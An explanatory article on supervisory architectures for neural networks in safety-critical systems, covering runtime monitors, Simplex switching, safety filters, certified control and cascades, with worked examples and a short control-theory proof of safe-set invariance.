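# Supervisory and multi-stage architectures for neural networks in safety-critical systems

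## Why a neural network is given a monitor, and what the parts are

A supervisory architecture lets engineers use a component that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, in a machine whose failure can injure or kill. The network does the normal work, while simpler components check its inputs, internal state or commands as the machine runs and take control away from it when a check fails. Engineers usually call this runtime assurance, and versions of it exist for cars, aircraft, spacecraft and robot arms.

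### A car and a distance rule

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated one of the simplest examples of a monitored neural network. A single network takes in sensor data and outputs driving commands for a car. A separate device reads a lidar, a laser range sensor that the network does not use. If the car comes within the minimum safe distance of an obstacle and the network does not brake, the device triggers emergency braking.

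School mechanics gives a simple version of that distance. A car at speed $v$, with a delay $t_r$ before the brakes bite and a deceleration $a$ afterwards, stops within

$$d_{\min} = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The simulated car had a top speed of 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. If the delay is half a second and the deceleration is 7 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres to stop from that speed. The monitor only has to compare a measured distance with the computed stopping distance. An engineer can read this check in a minute and test it at every speed the car can reach.

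The network here is the *primary controller*, the component that normally does the task. The distance check is the *monitor*, which judges whether the primary controller's input, internal state or output is acceptable. Emergency braking is the *fallback*, the simpler controller or fixed manoeuvre that takes over after a rejection. A *switching rule* fixes when control passes to the fallback and, in more elaborate systems, when the network may have it back. Monitor, switching rule and fallback together form the *supervisory layer*. (Names vary a good deal. Some papers write "supervisor" or "checker" for the monitor, and Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, also found "safety kernel" and "safety manager".)

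The fallback moves the car towards a *safe state*, which for this car is standing still. Standing still is a poor safe state in the fast lane of a motorway, and an aircraft has no equivalent, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

A monitor also has to act while the fallback can still succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car violates no safety limit yet because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. It has left the *safe set*, the states from which an available control law can keep the system within its limits from then on. The 21 metres in the example mark the edge of that set for a car at 50 km/h with a fixed obstacle ahead.

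### Why the usual verification breaks down

Engineers verify ordinary safety software against a specification of what the program must do. Reviewers read the code, and testers run enough cases to exercise all of it. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, prescribes such techniques. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* that source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not carry over to deep networks, because a network may consist of hundreds of millions of numerical weights with no human-readable logic to review.

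The deeper problem is that the network has no full specification. Developers use networks to find pedestrians in camera images because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. They train the network on labelled examples instead, and its behaviour on other inputs is whatever that training happened to produce. Ferreira and colleagues add that engineers can hardly trace an output back to the reasons for it, and that image data have too many dimensions for any set of tests to cover the whole operational design domain (the stated conditions under which the system should work). Networks also give wrong answers with high confidence scores, so the score alone is not enough to detect errors.

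The network also keeps changing. Established practice, as Terrosi and colleagues describe it, is to change a safety-critical system as little as possible and to record each change clearly. Makers of autonomous vehicles instead collect data from their fleets and retrain the network. Retraining changes the network's weights but produces no list of how its behaviour has changed. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, warned that a network can forget earlier correct responses while it learns new ones, so the previous version's test results are weak evidence of how the new version will behave.

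Proofs about neural networks exist, and Hobbs and colleagues cite several efforts to build provably safe deep network controllers. But they judge that such systems are often too complex and changeable for rigorous guarantees.

### Why testing alone cannot close the gap

If nobody can inspect the network well enough, one could still test it by flying or driving it and counting the failures, but the very long time this takes makes it difficult.

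In civil aviation, the customary limit for a catastrophic failure condition is $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from a goal of less than one accident per ten million hours for all systems together, divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

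Littlewood and Strigini then work out what failure-free running is worth as evidence. Suppose a system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and the observer starts with no prior opinion about its reliability. The probability that it survives a further $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, the probability is one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion requires a billion failure-free hours, or roughly 114,000 years for a single aircraft. Testing many copies at once still takes too long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that with 10,000 copies of a system that has a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years. Any modification may also introduce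 a new fault, and only another long failure-free run can show that it did not.

The aviation figure formally excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini think this exemption is unreasonable when engineers quantify the other risks, and their argument is weakened only if the reader accepts the exemption.

Road vehicles have a less demanding safety target than aircraft. In 2022, Terrosi and colleagues wrote that road testing was not a feasible way to show that a car matches or clearly beats human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since reported on more than 270 million fully autonomous miles up to the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than its human benchmark. This is strong statistical evidence about a working service, but it came after deployment and from what Quartz (2026) describes as exclusively pre-mapped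 urban roads. It also covers complete vehicles, including any internal checks they carry, so it cannot show how safe a network would be on its own. The total is still small by aviation standards, since at an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, 270 million miles is 13.5 million hours, a little over 1% of a billion hours.

### Harden the network, or build a second channel

Developers can respond by improving the network until it is dependable enough for the safety-critical path. Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019) reviewed this work in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*. They collected 54 methods for addressing ten recurring challenges but found no agreed set of best practices. They also describe an alternative, a redundant supervisory channel that is built by conventional engineering and takes the network off the safety-critical path. They excluded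 systems with such a channel from their review because the network's failures are then arguably no longer safety-critical. A project can use both approaches, but the discussion below concerns the supervisory channel.

A monitor is attractive because the component that needs a safety proof is no longer the difficult one. A distance rule does not have to account for traffic law, passenger comfort or the route. Hobbs and colleagues observe that verifying such a mechanism gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the primary controller. They caution that runtime assurance should raise confidence in a system but does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

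### Misses, false alarms and what they cost

The supervisory layer either intervenes or stays out, and an intervention was either needed or not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Supervisory layer intervenes | Supervisory layer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervention needed** | Accident averted, provided the fallback acts in time | Miss: the hazard becomes an accident |
| **Intervention not needed** | False alarm: an interruption for nothing | Normal service |

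"Needed" here means that the network would have crashed if left alone, which nobody can observe on a real road. Terrosi and colleagues observed it in simulation. They recorded each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived, then replayed the same trip with the monitor's alerts logged. On trips that ended in a crash, they armed the emergency brake only for the last two seconds and counted any earlier alert as a false alarm.

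*Coverage* is the share of the hazards created by the primary controller that the supervisory layer prevents from becoming accidents. If the network alone would have crashed 100 times and the layer averts 90 of those crashes, coverage is 0.9. A monitor that detects the obstacle but brakes too late earns no credit. Coverage matters because of a simple product:

$$\text{accident rate} = \text{hazard rate} \times (1 - \text{coverage}).$$

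If a network creates one hazard every 10,000 km and the layer above it has coverage 0.99, there will be one accident per million kilometres. Testers can estimate these two factors separately with far less driving than measuring the accident rate directly would take. Nuclear engineers set requirements in a similar way. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* reports a requirement of $10^{-3}$ failures per demand for the primary protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in England. Testing can support a claim at this level, because a system that failed once in a thousand demands would have only about a one in twenty chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

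Terrosi and colleagues nevertheless call this shortcut illusory, because a monitor's coverage depends on the controller it is paired with. Further training may reduce the number of hazards the network creates, but also leave a larger share of the kinds its monitor handles badly. A coverage figure measured before that training then no longer applies.

False alarms can also do harm. Hard braking for no reason can get a car hit from behind. It also reduces *availability*, the share of the time in which the system delivers its normal service without being stopped or overridden. Designers have to accept some risk, because a car that never moves has a perfect safety record but zero availability. Ferreira and colleagues give a realistic example in which a laser can detect that something is ahead, but not whether it is a pedestrian, which requires a full stop, or a moving vehicle, for which slight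 deceleration may be enough. A monitor that stops the car for every object is easy to specify but makes the car nearly useless. To distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, the monitor needs richer data such as camera images, and interpreting those images is the task that required a neural network in the first place.

The product formula also does not account for *common-cause failure*, in which one condition makes the primary controller and its monitor fail together. If each overlooks one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both overlook the same obstacle once in a million. But if thick fog accounts for half of the network's failures and also blinds the lidar, both fail together at least once in 2,000 obstacles, which is 500 times as often. Separate sensors and design teams reduce the overlap but do not remove it. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments with independently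 written programs showed a much smaller gain than independence would predict, partly because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other.

### From interlocks to Simplex to networks

Devices that override a machine when a safety limit is crossed are much older than neural networks. An interlock cuts the power when someone opens a guard, and a circuit breaker trips when the current is too large. The monitor/actuator pair applies the same idea to computer control, with one channel that issues commands and a second that checks them and can shut the first off.

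Most later work cites the Simplex architecture, which began as a response to a maintenance problem. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that rejected a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had halted production. The standard protection, running identical software on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not help, because the vote overrides an upgrade installed on a minority of the computers and lets through any bug in an upgrade installed on the majority. Simplex instead lets a new, unverified controller run the plant and keeps a trusted one ready to take over.

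Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one has been verified. The fast program may rearrange the list but cannot alter any item. Its result is checked in a single pass to confirm that it is in order, and a timer limits how long it can take. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does. A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Simplex therefore applies a weaker test. It rejects any command that could carry the system outside the region where the simple controller can still keep it stable, and accepts all others. Control theory supplies the proof. The argument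 does not depend on what the complex component is, and in one of Sha's examples it is a hospital patient pressing a button for more morphine.

In the early 2000s, Kurd and Kelly reported, citing a review for Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), that industry used neural networks in safety-related work only in advisory roles because there was no convincing safety argument for them. They already mentioned output monitors as a possible remedy. Henriksson and colleagues describe one exception, an industrial process controller that used a neural network and handed control to a conventional controller when the network's predictions differed too much from the measured output.

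Neural networks moved beyond advisory roles because cars and drones needed perception that only deep learning could provide. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes monitors as a form of run-time certification, which moves some assurance work from development into operation. It cites the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, as an example. A newer HSE report on about 250 industrial uses of AI lists control of autonomous vehicles, robots and process plant among its main areas, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*. Researchers meanwhile adapted Simplex to learned controllers. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) traces this work through the Neural Simplex Architecture, which pairs a neural controller with a verified baseline controller, to versions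 in which each of several cooperating machines runs its own local check.

The parts have changed little. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still combines a learned controller, a runtime monitor and a verified safe controller, and the safe controller still doesn't have to do everything the learned one can.

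## How the stages can be arranged

An aircraft on final approach can use a neural network to find the runway in each camera image, so that other software can work out the aircraft's position. Problems can arise in the flight conditions, the image, the network, or the way the aircraft uses the network's output, and engineers have put monitors at each of these points. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) describes three monitors built around one runway network, two that act before the network runs and one that acts afterwards.

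### Checks before the network runs

An *ODD check* tests whether the system is operating inside its operational design domain. For the runway network, this domain requires that the runway has standard markings, the aircraft is on the approach to exactly one runway, the whole runway is in view, and the weather is clear daylight. The aircraft counts as on the approach if it is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and at most 4 degrees off to either side, with roll, pitch and yaw in fixed ranges. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors would supply these measurements in flight, so the check does not need the camera. If any measurement is out of range, the monitor discards the image before the network processes it.

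Engineers can verify rules like these and regulators can certify them, but the rules cover only conditions that someone has specified and a sensor can measure. The dataset behind the experiment recorded position and attitude but not weather, so the monitor could enforce only the approach limits and would accept an aircraft in the right place in thick fog. Specifying the domain is also difficult. Only 64% of the published training images met the approach limits that Dario and colleagues used, and they dropped the others before training.

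An *OOD check* compares the input with the training data and rejects it if it is too different. The runway version computes each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. The developers measure the same properties on all training images and mark the extreme ends of each range, for instance the outermost 1%, as values on which the network has had too little training. The check rejects an image if even one of its properties falls in those extremes.

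An out-of-distribution (OOD) check on image statistics such as average brightness catches heavy fog or a noisy sensor, which change the whole image. It is much weaker at detecting new content, such as a lorry parked on the runway, which barely alters the average brightness. To detect the lorry, a monitor has to interpret the scene, and monitors that can do this are themselves learned from data. An OOD check also does not account for how robust the network is, so it will reject a hazy image that the network would have read correctly.

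### Checks on the network's activity and output

An *OMS check* looks for signs that this particular network is giving a wrong answer, whether or not the input is unusual. Testing for that directly isn't possible during a landing, because it would require knowing where the runway really is, so the runway monitor uses an indirect test. During development, it records the values in the network's last internal layer for every correct detection, groups them, and draws a "box" around each group, which sets a permitted range for each value. In flight, it rejects any detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

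A monitor can also reject answers with low confidence scores. It can run several networks on the same image and reject the image when their answers differ widely. It can also watch the output over time, since a real runway does not jump sideways or vanish between two frames. Many published "OOD detectors" belong in this group by the definitions of Dario and colleagues, because they read the network's internal values. An alarm from such a detector may mean a strange input or a misread ordinary one, and there is no way to tell which.

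Every OMS check misses errors in which the network's internal values resemble those of a correct detection. If the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway in this way, the image passes.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that a monitor that judges only the output doesn't need a model of how the network turns inputs into outputs, but somebody must then define a safe output without reference to the input that produced it. This is hard for a runway position but much easier for a steering angle at a known speed.

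A stage can also correct a result instead of rejecting it. One scheme for cars replaces an estimated value, such as the grip between tyre and road, with a worst-case value whenever the network's estimated uncertainty is too high. Another enlarges every box that an object detector draws, by a factor derived from the detector's localisation errors in training, so that the box always contains the whole object. Fenn and colleagues are sceptical of both schemes. The first depends on the network's own uncertainty estimate, which is least trustworthy when the network is confidently wrong. The second cannot help when the detector misses an obstacle, because there is no box to enlarge.

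### The serial chain

The three monitors run in a chain, with the ODD check first, then the OOD check, the network and finally the OMS check. Any one of the monitors can reject the image. The order partly reflects computing needs. Comparing six numbers with fixed limits takes almost no computing, image statistics take a little more, and the OMS check has to wait until the network has run. This order also lets the OOD check remove most corrupted images before they reach the OMS monitor, which did poorly on them in the runway experiment. The OMS monitor uses the network's internal values, so a disturbance that disrupts the network can disrupt the monitor too.

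False alarms add up in a chain of checks. If each of three checks wrongly rejects 10% of good images, independently of the others, the chain passes only $0.9^3$, or about 73%, of the good images.

Some learned monitors are too slow for a chain that has to judge each command. *ReAP* (2026), which describes a failure monitor for robots, compares the run times of several monitors with that of a robot's *policy*, the network that turns observations into movements. The policy took 67 milliseconds per run, while the monitors took between about 10 and 776 milliseconds. The slowest monitor took more than eleven times as long as the policy, so it can only assess movements that the robot has already made.

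The runway experiment does not cover what happens after an image is rejected, when a real aircraft would still need a position. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify, for every monitored condition, the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event.

### Guarding the command

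The remaining arrangements check what the machine is about to do, whereas the earlier ones check information. They come from two old aviation patterns that Fenn and colleagues describe. The *active-monitor* pattern works like the monitor/actuator pair. It prevents wrong output but leaves nothing in control. In the *backup* pattern, a second function takes over when the main one signals its own failure, but there is little evidence that neural networks can do this reliably. Industry therefore usually combines the two patterns, using a separate monitor that switches to a backup.

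The combination also determines where the verification effort goes. Civil aviation gives each function a development assurance level from A, the most demanding, to E. In a system that needs level A, current practice would assign A to the monitor and backup and allow C for the complex function. Fenn and colleagues list three conditions for allowing the lower level. The neural network must reach at least level C, the monitor must detect all of the network's failure conditions under all operating conditions, and no failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail. Isolation can meet the third condition, but Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone can meet the first two for a neural network.

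#### Commander and monitor

A self-driving car offers the clearest version. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, describe a commander that processes sensor data, maps the free space around the car and plans a trajectory through it. The monitor has its own, simpler perception software and produces its own map of free space. A small checker then tests one thing, whether the commander's trajectory lies entirely inside the monitor's free space. If it does, the checker passes the trajectory to the actuators. If any part of it falls outside, the checker sends nothing, and a backup system has to take over. Engineers call a component *fail-silent* when it goes quiet on failure like this. (The arrangement also goes by the name *doer/checker*.)

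Here the false alarms come from a difference in precision. The commander outlines a parked car tightly and plans a path that clears it by a safe margin. The monitor's simpler software draws a larger outline around the same car. The path crosses the edge of that outline, so the checker rejects a safe trajectory even though neither channel has malfunctioned. The opposite error, an obstacle missing from the monitor's map, lets an unsafe trajectory through. Mehmed and colleagues leave that case to other measures, such as diverse design and certification.

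#### Simplex switching

The Simplex architecture needs no second opinion on the route. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in its most compact form:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in the safe set} \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command from the primary controller, $u_{\text{b}}$ the command from the fallback, and $u_{\text{act}}$ the one that reaches the machine.

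The car from the previous section needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h. In this example, it is travelling at that speed 22 metres from a stationary obstacle, and the network commands it to hold speed. A monitor that decides ten times a second predicts that the car will travel 1.4 metres before the next decision, leaving 20.6 metres. That is too little distance to stop, so the monitor rejects the command now, while the car can still stop in time.

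The network keeps control only in states from which engineers have proved that the fallback can recover, and these are usually fewer than the states it could actually recover from. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to enlarge the proven region by using several fallback controllers. Their system determines at run time which region is safe in the current context and can switch between fallbacks during a recovery. Computing these regions and proving the switching rule correct are problems in control theory.

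#### The safety filter

A safety filter uses a safe set too, but it does not hand the machine to another controller. It computes the permitted command that is closest to the one the network wanted:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to } u \text{ keeping the system in the safe set.}$$

If the network commands a steady speed but light braking would be enough to keep the car safe, the car brakes lightly. A basic Simplex system would instead apply its fallback command, which may be full braking. The override is partial and ends as soon as the network's own command is safe again.

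The filter has to solve this optimisation problem at every step, so it needs more computing power. Sources disagree about how smooth the result is. Hobbs and colleagues associate *chatter*, a rapid flicking between commands that wears out actuators, with switching, and present filters as the solution. Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a drawback of filters. They probably disagree because chatter depends on how a filter is built and how often it runs, so designers can't safely assume that a filter's output will be smooth.

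#### Certified control

Both Simplex and the safety filter depend on an accurate estimate of the machine's state. In a car, software must estimate that state from cameras and lidar, often with neural networks. Even with a perfect switching rule, the car can hit an obstacle that the perception software has missed. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues argue in *Certified Control* (2021) that adding simple perception to the monitor does not solve this problem. They want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents accidents across a wide range of conditions), but think a conventional monitor for a car cannot be all three.

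For example, snowflakes reflect a lidar's laser, so the sensor reports many points close to the car. Software that separates snow from obstacles is complicated and hard to verify. A crude threshold is easy to verify, but if the monitor brakes only when 90% of the points are close, the car may hit a motorcycle that fills less of the view. With a low threshold, the monitor stops the car for the snow itself.

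Certified control gives the hard work to the primary controller and makes it prove the result. Along with each proposed action, the controller must submit a *certificate* containing the action, a selection of sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose among them but cannot invent any. In the snow case, the controller removes the points it takes for snowflakes and submits the others as evidence that the lane is clear. Each remaining point shows that the laser travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor then checks that

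- every point is at least the stopping distance away;
- the points reach across the full width and height of the lane;
- no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a fixed limit.

If the controller wrongly deletes the points on a fallen branch, the evidence has a gap, and the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates despite the confetti and rejected those from a controller they had altered to ignore the cables.

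The monitor has 32 lines of code, which the team verified by hand, while the controller has 2,162. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, since 2,064 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries and only 98 to the certificate code. But someone verifying the controller would have to verify the libraries too.

The guarantee is exact but narrow. It rules out only obstacles that are both wider and taller than the permitted gaps, so the check can miss a tall, thin pole. The check also does not distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. A bug that produces a bad certificate will stop the car even on an empty road. The controller must also be able to output a justification for its actions based on sensor readings, which a single network that maps camera images to steering commands does not do.

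### Passing doubtful cases on

In a *cascade*, a fast stage handles the ordinary cases and passes those it rejects as doubtful to a slower model or a person, rather than straight to the fallback.

Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, built a cascade for reading German road signs. A gatekeeper network estimates how likely the first classifier is to be right about an image. If the estimate is above 0.9, the system uses that classifier's answer. Otherwise the image goes to a second gatekeeper and classifier, whose training concentrated on images the first gatekeeper rejected, and, if rejected again, to a third pair. If all three gatekeepers reject the image, the system gives no answer and defers to an outside decision maker, which would typically trigger a safety measure such as slowing down.

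| On 12,630 test images | Right | Wrong | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three-stage cascade | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

Most of the benefit comes from declining to answer. Compared with the first classifier alone, the later classifiers raised the share of correct answers by less than two percentage points and cut the share of wrong answers by almost 30 points. The classifiers were tiny networks, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how well a good sign reader would perform. The system gave no answer for 28% of road signs, and a car would need a very good plan for handling those cases.

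Delay is a further problem for a moving machine, which keeps moving while the slower stage works. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone controller designed to account for this delay. The fast stage turns a description of the scene into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that puts similar descriptions close together, and compares it with embeddings from earlier normal flights. The developers set the similarity threshold so that 95% of normal scenes pass. If a scene fails, the system sends it to a large language model, which decides whether the drone may continue or should divert to one of several landing areas.

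Meanwhile, the flight planner computes a path to each available landing area and makes all the paths share the same first stretch, which is long enough to cover the language model's maximum response time. After the alarm, the drone flies this stretch, usually slowing down, and can still reach every area when the model responds. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the area that the model chose. It did so 23% of the time with a planner that ignored the delay, and 15% of the time with one that started planning only after the danger was recognised.

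The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, but measured response times for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning averaged 18.9 seconds. At its typical speed of 2.5 metres per second, the drone would fly about 47 metres in that time instead of about 4. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the answer arrives within the assumed time limit, and it covers whether the drone can reach the chosen area, not whether the area is a good choice. In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Models have improved a lot since 2024, but the planner still needs a firm limit on the delay.

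Some designs give the slow stage only problems that can wait. Sentinel, a robot monitor described in *Physical AI* (2026), uses a statistical check to detect erratic movement. It calls a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, only for less urgent failures, such as a robot that moves smoothly but makes no progress on its task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that the statistical check caught 99% of erratic failures. Even a stage meant to be fast needs to be timed on the actual machine, though. In the *ReAP* comparison, this check took 224 milliseconds, more than three times as long as the policy it was monitoring.

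A human can also be the slow stage. Jackson and colleagues consider handing a car back to its driver problematic, because people's attention fades when they have nothing to do. The delay is then long and hard to bound, and the drone planner cannot tolerate such a delay.

A system can also send different types of input to different components. One collision-avoidance design for unmanned aircraft uses neural networks for most situations, which saves memory and power, and a conventional lookup table for those where the networks perform poorly. Fenn and colleagues note that each channel is solely responsible for its share of the inputs, so the networks must still meet the strictest requirements, even though the design resembles a safety architecture.

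### Choices that every arrangement has to make

**Sensors.** A monitor with its own sensors can detect conditions that degrade the network's input, such as low light. Proponents of model-centred assurance, cited by Fenn and colleagues, argue that the monitor should instead use the same inputs as the primary controller, because designers will always give the controller the better perception. Sharing inputs brings back common-cause failure, and designers can also share inputs by accident. If a monitor takes images that the network's own software has already cleaned up, an error in the cleaning affects both, so the cleaning software needs the same level of assurance as the monitor. *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, by Biondi, Nesti and colleagues, proposes a compromise in which simple older sensors feed both the network and the monitor, and high-performance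 sensors feed only the network. It separates them this way because drivers for advanced cameras usually exist only for large operating systems that nobody has certified.

A monitor can follow written rules or be learned from data. Rules are easier to verify, but a rule for detecting inputs unlike the training images needs statistics from those images. Biondi and colleagues suggest that recognising a faulty command may be far simpler than computing a correct one, in which case a monitor could be a network small enough to verify completely. In the road-sign cascade, however, the gatekeepers are much larger than the classifiers they guard. This doesn't refute the idea, because classifying signs is not control, but a project still has to demonstrate that a simple monitor is sufficient.

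**One-way or two-way communication.** In the basic commander and monitor pair, information flows only from the commander to the monitor. Mehmed and colleagues add a return path that sends the monitor's map of free space to the commander, which then plans only where both maps show free space. The commander therefore steers around the monitor's oversized outlines of obstacles, which makes the ride somewhat less comfortable. A faulty monitor can make the commander too cautious but cannot make it plan through space that its own map marks as occupied. Using a model checker, they proved that the monitor then rejects a correctly working commander's trajectory only if the monitor itself is faulty. The proof assumes that two working channels always leave room for a common path. This may be false in a narrow street with a coarse monitor, in which case the monitor may again reject a safe trajectory.

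The monitor must be isolated from the network's software so that it keeps running if that software crashes. Designers can use separate hardware or divide one computer with a *hypervisor*, software that runs several operating systems in separate compartments. In the hypervisor design of Biondi and colleagues, only the trusted compartment can access the actuators, and a timer triggers the fallback if the network's command is late. The monitor's inputs also need checking. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a fighter aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system, which must not respond to a failed navigation unit by rolling the aircraft upside down and pulling it into the ground. Protection that depends on a remote service needs a local substitute for when the connection drops.

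**Return of control.** An *unlatched* system gives control back to the network as soon as the danger condition clears. If the network still outputs the same action, the system may switch back and forth many times a second. A *latched* system keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time, a stable position or a person's approval. A system with *hysteresis* falls between the two. It returns control once the state is well inside the safe region, not merely back across its edge. Latching reduces availability after every false alarm.

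**A safe state.** Hobbs and colleagues list alternatives for machines that cannot simply stop. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can move to an orbit that avoids collisions. The aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low, so somebody still has to land it. To detect problems earlier, Biondi and colleagues propose an optional simulator that runs a copy of the network's controller ahead of real time. With more warning, the fallback may be able to keep the machine working when an emergency stop would otherwise be the only option.

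### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Can catch | Blind to | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD check | Operation outside written limits | Network errors inside the limits; conditions that no sensor measures | A written domain and a sensor for each condition |
| OOD check | Inputs unlike the training data | Errors on familiar-looking inputs | Representative training data and a threshold |
| OMS check | Suspicious internal values, low confidence, inconsistent output | Errors that look like normal operation | Access to the network's values or outputs, and time for it to run |
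| Serial chain | Whatever any one stage catches | Errors that pass every stage | Tolerance for accumulated false alarms |
| Commander and monitor | Trajectories outside the monitor's free space | Obstacles missing from the monitor's map | Second perception channel; a backup |
| Simplex switching | Commands that would leave the safe set | Errors in the estimated state | Verified fallback, motion model, safe set |
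| Safety filter | The same commands, with smaller corrections | Errors in the estimated state | Motion model, safe set, fast optimisation |
| Certified control | Actions without enough sensor evidence | Hazards outside the certificate's terms, such as thin poles | Trusted sensors; a controller that can produce evidence |
| Cascade with deferral | Cases that the fast stage finds doubtful | Cases that the fast stage wrongly accepts; errors by the slower judge | A safe course of action that lasts until the answer arrives |

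## What control theory proves about switching and filtering

A short mathematical proof shows that, with either the Simplex architecture or a safety filter, a machine that starts safe stays safe whatever the neural network outputs. The proof requires an exact definition of the safe set.

### Safe now and safe from now on

For a car driving towards a parked lorry, the *state* $x$ consists of the gap to the lorry, $d$, and the car's speed, $v$. The only safety limit is that the gap must not fall below zero. Hobbs and colleagues call the set of states that break no limit at this moment the *constraint set*, $C_A$. A car can be in this set and still be certain to crash, like the earlier car two feet from a wall.

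The safe set, $C_S$, excludes such states. It lies inside the constraint set and satisfies

$$x(t_0) \in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C_S \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0.$$

Once the state is in the safe set, it stays there. Control engineers call this *forward invariance*. It depends on both the machine and the control law, so the same car has a smaller safe set if its fallback controller brakes at 3 m/s² than if it brakes at 5 m/s². The *viability kernel* is the largest safe set that any available control law could achieve, and if the state starts outside it, no controller can prevent a violation.

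If the car's fallback is full braking at 5 m/s², a single function describes its safe set:

$$h(x) = d - \frac{v^2}{10}, \qquad C_S = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}.$$

The value of $h$ is the gap that would remain if the car braked fully to a stop. Under full braking, the gap $d$ shrinks at the rate $v$. The stopping distance $v^2/10$ shrinks at the rate $2v \times 5/10$, which is also $v$, so $h$ stays constant. A car that starts with $h \ge 0$ therefore keeps $h \ge 0$ until it stops, which proves that the set is invariant.

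Finding such a function is much harder for an aircraft or a walking robot. Hobbs and colleagues report that methods for computing invariant sets generally scale badly to machines with many state variables.

### The Simplex rule

Suppose the car's state $x$ is in $C_S$ at a check, and the network proposes a command $u$. The monitor uses a model of the car, $F$, to predict the state at the next check, $x' = F(x, u)$.

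The monitor accepts the command if $x'$ lies in $C_S$. Otherwise, it rejects the command and the fallback brakes, which keeps the car in $C_S$ because the set is invariant under braking. Either way, the car will be in $C_S$ at the next check, so by induction a car that starts in $C_S$ never leaves it. The general rule is to accept a command only if it leads to a state from which the fallback can keep the system safe.

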